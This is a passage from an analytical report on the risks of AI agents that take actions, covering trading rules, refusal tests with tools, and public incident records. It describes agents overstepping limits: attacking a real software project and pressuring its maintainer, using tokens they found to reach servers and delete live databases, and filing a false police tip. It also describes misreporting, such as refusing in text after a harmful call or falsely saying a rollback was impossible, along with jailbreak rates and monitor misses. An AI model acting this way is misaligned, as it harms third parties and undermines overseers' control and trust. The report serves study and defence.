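The second kind of rule is the SEC's 2010 market access rule. It requires brokers to automatically block orders that would exceed set credit or capital limits, and to have controls against orders that are too large, wrongly priced or apparently duplicated. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The rule applies to the order itself, whether the error came from a mistyped number or a software fault.

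The market access rule suits action hazards because it requires a control at the last point before an order takes effect. But the rule was in force when Knight failed, and the firm believed it complied. Five months earlier, its chief executive had signed a certificate confirming only that Knight had "processes" for complying. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in the rule's first enforcement case. Britain also required trading firms to have systems that prevent erroneous orders, but Citigroup still had no limit on the total value of a basket. Rules like these depend on someone checking that the limit exists and stops the order.

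### AI agents that trade

The 2026 guidance on model risk does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced plans to request information on how banks use them. Until regulators do more, a bank has to rely on its own risk management for these systems. A language model that advises a trader therefore falls outside the guidance, even though the guidance was written for models that give advice and may have covered the older statistical model it replaces.

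The market access rule still applies when an agent sends orders through a US broker. The broker's limits cover every order, whether a person, a fixed program or a language model produced it. Those limits should catch an agent that repeats an order thousands of times, as Knight's router did. They would probably not catch an agent that misunderstands a client and buys an ordinary amount of the wrong share, because the size and price would look normal. The rule also doesn't cover actions other than orders, such as sending a client's details to the wrong person.

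FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has begun to address these gaps. The FINRA (2025) oversight report has a new section on generative AI, and its January 2026 follow-up, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes how agents differ from the staff and software that brokers are used to supervising. Agents lack the unwritten knowledge that employees pick up on the job. They may act without human approval, or exceed what the user intended or had authority to allow. FINRA also warns that it can be difficult to trace what an agent did over many steps, which would make an investigation like the one into Knight harder.

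These are warnings about potential risks, whereas the findings on Knight and Citigroup came from actual losses. But the warnings concern a problem that limits on price and size cannot solve. A broker can set a maximum order value without knowing why a client wants to trade, but to recognise that an agent has exceeded its authority, the broker needs a record of what the client authorised and has to check each order against it.

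## What tests of tool-using AI agents measure

A broker would have less need to check an agent's orders if its model reliably refused to do what it shouldn't. Developers usually test for this by sending a model harmful requests in chat and counting the refusals. This is a sensible test of an advisory system, but applying the result to an agent assumes that a model that refuses to describe an act will also refuse to carry it out. Several research teams have tested this assumption by giving models the same request as a chat question and as a task to carry out.

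### The same request in chat and with tools

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) matches 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser with equivalent chat requests. In one chat request, the user wants an email that persuades somebody to reveal their social security number. The browser version names the recipient, and the agent can send the email itself. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. When people reworded the tasks to get around refusals, the agent attempted 98%.

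Browser agents' much longer inputs do not seem to explain the weaker refusals, because putting about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of web page content in front of the chat requests did not have a similar effect. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites another web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the underlying model had refused in chat.

GPT-4o is long out of date, and a request to send an email differs from a request to write one. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept the request fixed and changed the setting one step at a time. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set for agents. The table gives the share of requests each model refused.

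| Model | Chat only | Tools visible, but told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

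In chat, Qwen3-32B looks slightly safer than Gemma-4-12B, but with tools it refuses less than half as often. A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that encouraged tool use made little difference when no tools were available. Making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop in refusals, even though the model still had instructions to answer in prose.

Rodríguez and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. These still differed between harmful and harmless requests when tools were present, but it took a stronger signal of harm for the models to refuse. If that is right, teaching a model more about what is harmful may not help much. The comparison between chat and tool use is imperfect because the researchers used another model to judge chat answers, but judged tool use by whether the model had called the relevant function. They also switched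 off extended reasoning where they could, and many agents now rely on it.

A model may refuse a request in chat but make an unsafe tool call in response to the same request when it has tools, and an average refusal rate doesn't show this. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in five open-weight models, using tasks from finance, healthcare, education and law. It used fixed rules to flag unsafe tool calls, such as those that skipped a required approval. Between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call once tools were available.

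Command R's 10% rate partly reflects how seldom it uses tools. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also tended not to use tools for legitimate requests. Safety instructions in the system prompt lowered the rate for every model, but by very different amounts. The rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The prompts for the tool versions named particular tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

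### Refusals that come too late

A model can also refuse a request in its text and carry it out with its tools in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of the time for this, using mock tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law. They scored the tool calls and the final text separately. In one run, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, although it had already requested and exported the protected data.

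Of the six models, GPT-5.2 most often made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final text. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, it refused in its final text in 266 runs and had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. With a system prompt that stressed safety, the six models still produced 219 such cases in total. Open-weight models behave similarly. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful calls by seven models came with a refusal in the same turn.

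These refusals came after the agent had already acted, but someone who reviews only the final answers would record them as successes. They would have been enough in a system that only gives advice, because the user would have got nothing.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text can also reduce its harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* describes a small trial in which researchers trained models on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals. Some models then made fewer harmful calls without losing useful ones, but Llama-3.2-3B also used tools less often for legitimate requests.

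Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a hard block, which checked each tool call against written rules and stopped the forbidden ones. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the block as without it, although the experiment could have missed reductions smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points. But the block reduced how often private data reached the model's answer, by between 6 points (Claude) and 31 points (GLM-4.7).

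In its reasoning, Claude sometimes relied on such a block. In one run it identified the request as an attempt to get around its safety rules, noted that the tools had their own access controls, and then tried to read four production passwords and keys. The block stopped the calls, which would otherwise have gone through.

### An attack on a real software project

In all of these tests, somebody asked for something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, encountered a different problem in July 2026 while testing how well models could attack computer systems. It had asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, such tests are deliberately run under permissive conditions, with internet access on and some safety filters off.

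In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unconnected with the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations.

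During the test, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run with simulated tools to find out whether better information would have stopped the model (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In long tasks, software regularly condenses a model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

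With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, though the model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction was in the summary and might have worked better in the user's original request, but this failure rate is far too high for an instruction to be the only control.

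In the replays, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

The models' written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. For example, it inferred from a file meant for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the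 maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". It is a problem for monitoring because software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble may treat these invalid reasons as valid.

This evidence comes from difficult security tasks and may not apply to other work, but it is a good reason not to test a system that executes actions only by asking it questions. A hospital could ask its dosing assistant whether 770 mg is too much for a patient who weighs 70 kg and get the right answer every time. That would show that the assistant can recognise the error, but not that it would check for it before placing an order.

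### How quickly the rates change

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Each challenge began with a record of failed attempts, which gave the model a reason to look for another way. The table shows how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in their written reasoning when they did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
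|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The rate fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Among OpenAI's models it rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. An organisation that replaces the model inside its agent therefore needs to test the agent again, even if the new model comes from the same company and does better on everything else.

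The two models also scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier or if it were more capable. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of bounds, which is more reassuring if it would reason the same way outside a test.

### Harm that nobody intended

Most users of a dosing assistant or a calendar agent do not want to cause harm. The more relevant tests for them give an agent an ordinary task and measure whether it damages anything while doing it.

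Researchers who read 900 logs of agents working with files, text, spreadsheets and databases found four recurring kinds of failure. Agents acted before checking what was there, replaced a missing item with something similar, were distracted by irrelevant material, or broke down when the task became too demanding. The models tested were Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. On some tasks involving uncertainty, Llama did only slightly better than Granite, although it is more than ten times as large. DeepSeek was the most reliable, which the researchers attribute mainly to additional training rather than size.

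When an assistant substitutes another item for a missing one, the failure is worse if the assistant also acts on it. Suppose a doctor asks for a dose for Maria Lopez, who is not in the ward's records, and the assistant uses Mario Lopez's record instead. If it displays the dose beside his name, the doctor has a chance to notice the mistake. If it places the order, Mario gets a drug that was not meant for him. The 900 logs show how agents fail at their tasks, but like the MAST list of failures, they do not measure the resulting harm.

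Cartagena and Teixeira's control runs come closer to measuring accidental overreach. They gave the six models 3,887 legitimate requests, and the models made forbidden calls in 147 (3.8%). DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 92 of these, while Claude had none in 648 runs. With the system prompt that encouraged tool use, the rate was 7.7%, about four times the rate with either of the other two prompts.

The paper treats these cases as false alarms by its scoring rules, and some may be. But in one example, DeepSeek was asked to check a single setting, found it, and then requested the system's entire configuration, including its secrets. There was no sign that the model meant to misuse them. An organisation would still want to know about such a call, so at least some of the 3.8% looks like the accidental harm that refusal tests do not measure.

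Other tests put agents under pressure or simulate a wider range of tools. ODCV-Bench, which Cartagena and Teixeira review, gives agents performance targets and counts how often they break a constraint to meet them. The tested models rated their own actions as unethical in up to 93.5% of cases, another sign that a model can recognise an action as wrong and still take it. ToolEmu uses one language model to imitate the tools and another to rate the risk. The risk ratings agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.478).

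A published benchmark can also miss the risks of a particular system. Khoo and colleagues point out that tests such as AgentHarm show whether models can complete harmful tasks like fraud, but do not help developers find all the ways their own application could fail. For example, a test of fraud or file handling would not reveal that the dosing assistant's weight field accepts pounds.

### Harm from calls that only read

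Read-only calls can expose secrets even though they change nothing, which is a reason to require approval for them too. The configuration request in the control runs was a read-only call, and so were Claude's attempts to read passwords and keys. Once a secret is in the model's working text, it can appear in an answer or a later call, as the private appointment did when the calendar agent emailed Bob. Deleting the text afterwards doesn't help if someone has already seen it.

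In *Mind the GAP*, the share of runs with a neutral system prompt in which a model made a forbidden tool call and then revealed personal data in its answer ranged from 11% for Claude to 57% for GLM-4.7. Checking only the answers would have missed some leaks, because in some runs GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" in its text but put the real values, including social security numbers, into its tool calls.

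Reading can also do harm without revealing anything. Khoo and colleagues give the example of an agent that overwhelms a database with repeated or inefficient queries. If that happened to a hospital's records, doctors might be unable to open them, even though the agent had permission to make every query. An agent can also follow instructions it reads on a malicious website, so a read that looks harmless may lead to a harmful write.

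Requiring approval for every read would make an agent nearly useless. It would be more practical to limit which records the agent can read and how many queries it can send.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests use simulated tools because an agent with access to real ones could do real damage, such as deleting a database. But simulation affects the results. Gupta and colleagues scored models' tool calls without running them, so no model could stop after a bad result or make things worse with a second call. Cartagena and Teixeira's mock tools returned all the data they held, whatever the model had asked for. A real hospital database would probably reject some of those requests.

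Scoring calls one at a time can also miss harmful combinations. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences with a success rate of over 90%.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to deal with, because it can distort the result in either direction. A model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may do things it would not do to real people, and so look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of the runs in the 100 security challenges, so its figure of 32% may be too high. A model that suspects a test of its conduct may instead behave unusually well. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, but the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore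 can't tell how much of the fall from 60% reflects better conduct.

Believing that a task is simulated is a poor excuse for bad conduct, because the belief can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they got into other organisations' systems. AISI's researchers recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the test as simulated, which seems right for an agent with access to anything important.

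Finally, the rates give little indication of severity. Cartagena and Teixeira's main score counts a run in which a model reads one password the same as one in which it exports a whole patient database. The five stages in AISI's 100 challenges are more informative, because the first two have no effect outside the exercise and the last is an attempt to deliver malicious code. But even the last stage does not show how many people the code could have harmed or whether anyone could have undone the damage.

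The 60% and 3.8% figures are unsuitable as the error rate *e* in a calculation for a working system, because researchers chose the tasks to provoke or detect particular failures, and ordinary work contains a different mix of tasks. The tests also had no user approving each call, so they provide no estimate of *c*, the share of bad calls that a person would stop.

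## What incident reports show about agents in use

Incident reports cover real websites and databases, and damage that somebody had to repair, both of which the tests mostly lack. They can't supply an error rate either, because few of them record how much work agents did without incident. But a good report describes what the user asked for, what access the agent had and what stopped it, and an analyst needs these facts for any of the three methods.

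### Workarounds on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude models took on other people's websites and servers during evaluations or the company's own use of the models. Some of the sites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies. The examples in the table come from Park (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of the report.

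| Kind of action | Example | Where the behaviour appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands through a software flaw | Copied a script's code from a university server, then used a flaw to run a calculation there | Tests of web search and science; other internal evaluations |
| Submitting a sensitive form | Sent an invented tip to a police website | Tests of computer use; internal use |
| Getting round a token or fee | Found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and queried the server directly | A test of expert knowledge; internal use |
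| Getting round a tool's limits | Used a free link-shortening service because its own tool rejected long web addresses | Internal use; the operator of one such service also complained |

None of these tasks called for an attack. The models were searching the web, filling in forms or analysing data when they met an obstacle. In the university case, Claude Mythos Preview needed a public tool for a scientific analysis, but the tool returned an error, so it ran the calculation on somebody else's server. A chatbot without tools could only have reported the problem or made up a result.

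Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude can't finish a task as given and works around the restriction instead of stopping. How often this happens is unknown. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected.

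According to Park, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary in each task. The company also accepts that users give agents vague tasks every day. Clearer instructions are worth having, but replays of the AI Security Institute's test showed that a model can continue an attack even when explicitly told not to.

Anthropic considers the impact of these cases minimal, and much less serious than the earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. In those incidents, the models got in through ordinary weaknesses such as weak passwords, as btw.media notes. In September, Anthropic had judged that such misconduct was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases don't refute this judgment, since none was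 as severe, but they make it less reassuring because the models also went past access controls during ordinary tasks such as a web search.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A hard block like this would have helped in every example in the table. According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tooling blocked all the cases it described, but the company already knew about those cases, and it would be more useful to know how many new ones the tooling misses.

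### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

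The agent acted by submitting the form, but any serious harm would have come through a detective who believed the tip and spent time on it or questioned somebody because of it. The case therefore combines an action hazard with a misinformation hazard, and the person at risk of being misled was the detective, not the agent's user. An analyst who looked only at the action might rate the severity as trivial because the agent just added a few lines of text to a database. Looking only for misinformation might lead an analyst to assume that the user would read the text first, when nobody read it before the agent submitted it.

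In ISO 14971 terms, the sequence of events leading to harm was incomplete, because the police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no officer was exposed to it. The spam filter served the same function as the pharmacist in the first failure table. But the filter belonged to the police, so Anthropic had no control over how well it worked, and a better-written tip might have got through.

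An approval step before submission would probably have caught this error, because a reviewer would have known that a language model had not witnessed anything. In a related case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, identifies these as 20 incomplete visa applications, which agents sent to the State Department in May and August after practice versions of the form failed to load. No technical control enforced the instruction to stop, and the "submit" button on the real site worked.

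The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The public accounts don't separate the time Anthropic took to find the tip from the time it then took to report it. If someone had read the log the next morning, the police could have discarded the tip within a day, although the same delay was too late to save the patient in the dosing example.

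### Three deleted databases

Coding agents provide clearer cases of damage, since a deleted database is easy to recognise. In each of the following three cases, the owner publicly described what happened.

| | Replit, July 2025 | DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Make no changes during a code freeze | Remove duplicate cloud resources | Do routine work in a test environment |
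| Permission used | Write access to the live database | The owner's access to the cloud account | A token the agent found in an unrelated file |
| Missing limit | Separate development and live databases | Deletion protection and an independent backup | A narrow token, and a delay before deletion |
| Damage reversed? | Yes, with a rollback | Yes, after about a day | Yes, within days |

Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent ran a command that erased live records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. It then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, the deletion could have become permanent.

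Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the deletion should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, which removes the agent's access to the live data. It also planned a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making any, which would turn it back into an advisory system. Both are better controls than a freeze that exists only as a message to the model.

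In the DataTalks.Club case, a person was overseeing the agent. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data-science courses there, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services according to a written description. Terraform keeps a file listing the services it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of existing services. He asked the agent to remove them. By then he had also supplied the old file, which described the live platform. The agent proposed Terraform's "destroy" command as the cleaner way to remove the duplicates, and Grigorev found this reasonable and did not stop it. The command deleted the live platform, including a database with 2.5 years of students' work.

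The file had the same role as the weight field that accepts pounds. The agent was wrong about what it was deleting, and "destroy", a sensible command for the duplicates, was disastrous for the services in the file. Grigorev could have checked, but he judged the command by the agent's explanation, which was based on the same error. His approval would not have counted as a second safeguard under Tran, Tran and Tran's condition that independent controllers take their data from different sources.

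Grigorev had also rejected Claude's good advice to keep the new project's infrastructure separate from the existing platform. He combined them to save a small amount each month. Amazon's support staff eventually restored the database from a copy that he could not see in his own account. He now reviews Terraform's plans and runs any destructive commands himself.

At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor ran into a credentials problem in a test environment. It looked for a workaround, found a token for the hosting company Railway, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete anything in the account. Railway kept the volume's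 backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

This looks like the persistence that Anthropic later described, with much worse consequences because the token was so powerful. An FMEA row for "agent edits the test environment" would have missed it because nobody had given the agent that token for the task, but a list of every credential the agent could read would have included the token. Nine seconds is far too short for a person to step in, whereas Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes. Railway recovered the data and added a delay before deletions take effect in the part of its service that the agent had used.

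All three owners got their data back, but two needed a hosting company's staff to find a copy. Recovery depended less on the command than on backups outside the agent's reach, which none of the owners had tested. Customers still went without the services in the meantime.

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the best public record of harm from a language model's advice. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who used ChatGPT believed the cases were real, so this was a misinformation hazard.

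Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of cases from around the world in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It passed 1,000 cases in the first half of 2026. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, who had no lawyer to check what the model produced.

The record of more than 1,000 court cases and only a few well-known deletions doesn't show that advice does more damage than action. Courts are unusually good at finding invented citations, because an opponent has a reason to look up every citation, the judge can do the same, and the decision is usually public. Someone who follows wrong advice about a medicine or a tax return has no opponent checking it. The harm in the court cases is also usually limited to fines, wasted hours and a damaged reputation, since a judge can disregard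 an invented citation.

An agent that filed documents by itself would remove the lawyer's check but leave the opposing side's and the judge's. More false citations would probably reach courts, but courts would probably catch many of them. This is much safer than the case of the dosing assistant, where the next check after the order might be the patient's reaction.

General incident databases do little to help compare the two kinds of hazard, because they classify cases by other criteria. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts reports from the public AI Incident Database by type of risk and by cause, including whether a person or an AI system caused the harm and whether it was intentional. A chatbot's false medical answer and an agent's deletion of a database can both count as unintentional harm caused by AI. For risk analysis, it would be more useful to record the last person who could have stopped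 the output before it took effect, if there was one. The entry for the Philadelphia tip would have to say that nobody could have stopped it before it was submitted, but that the police could have stopped it from taking effect afterwards.

### How people approve agents' actions

Usage data give some idea of how often a person can stop an agent. In a study of agent autonomy published in February 2026, Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other developers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

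At that rate, an agent that makes 500 tool calls a day takes about four irreversible actions. A person could carefully read four confirmation requests a day but not 500, which supports Doshi and colleagues' proposal to require confirmation only for actions that could cause a real loss.

Those actions are hard to recognise in time. Claude classified each call from limited information, which usually doesn't include whether a backup exists. All three database deletions would have looked irreversible but turned out to be reversible. Read-only calls that expose private data would look reversible, even though the exposure can't be undone. A person "involved in some way" may have approved the action or only started the task.

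In the same study, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is a reasonable way to supervise code edits, which are easy to undo, but it would not have prevented the loss of the PocketOS database.

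Anthropic's engineers reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users agreed to 93% of the approval requests they saw. Like the agreement rates in Utah's prescription pilot, this figure doesn't measure *c*, which here is the share of harmful actions that users refused.

The engineers did publish a comparable figure for software. They had built an automatic mode in which a classifier decides whether an action may run without the user's approval. They tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, so *c* was about 0.83. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, and all 52 were actions that someone had already noticed. Still, an organisation choosing between a classifier and a tired user approving actions would need the same figure for the user, and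 there is no good estimate of it for coding agents.

### Why the reports cannot be turned into rates

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos Preview, gives one of the few incident rates. The company's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or single responses by the model. The rate per task could be much higher, because an agent may produce hundreds of responses in one task. If it produced 200, and each had a 0.01% chance of containing an attempt, about 2% of tasks would include one. The real figure could be well below 2%, since 0.01% is an upper limit and several attempts may occur in the same task. It could also be higher if the monitoring missed some.

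Monitoring sometimes misses incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for security tests in which Claude had reached the internet by mistake, and found three break-ins. The search overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered the omission in August 2026, only because it was preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

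A company that searches this hard will report more incidents than one that doesn't look, so the number of reports is a poor way to compare companies. Outside review can help if the reviewers see the underlying records. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied on that report alone, so they could not have found an incident that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

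The number of reports may also rise for reasons unrelated to the agents' behaviour. After the visa applications became public, the White House told AI companies to immediately disclose unauthorised actions by their agents, according to Cross. More disclosures in 2027 would partly result from that demand.

Press coverage also distorts the record by favoring people with an audience and a dramatic story, as Lemkin and Crane both had. As with the trading losses, errors that people caught or quickly repaired mostly stay out of public view, so the known cases are better evidence of what happens when several limits are missing than of how often one of them works.

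Harm from advice is even harder to find. An agent's tool calls leave a record, so Anthropic could search for actions that nobody had noticed at the time. A chat log contains the advice but usually ends before the person acts on it. The researchers in Kenya could check the clinicians' final notes, but most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom or a contract leave no such record. If the advice was wrong, they may blame bad luck or never realize that anything went wrong.
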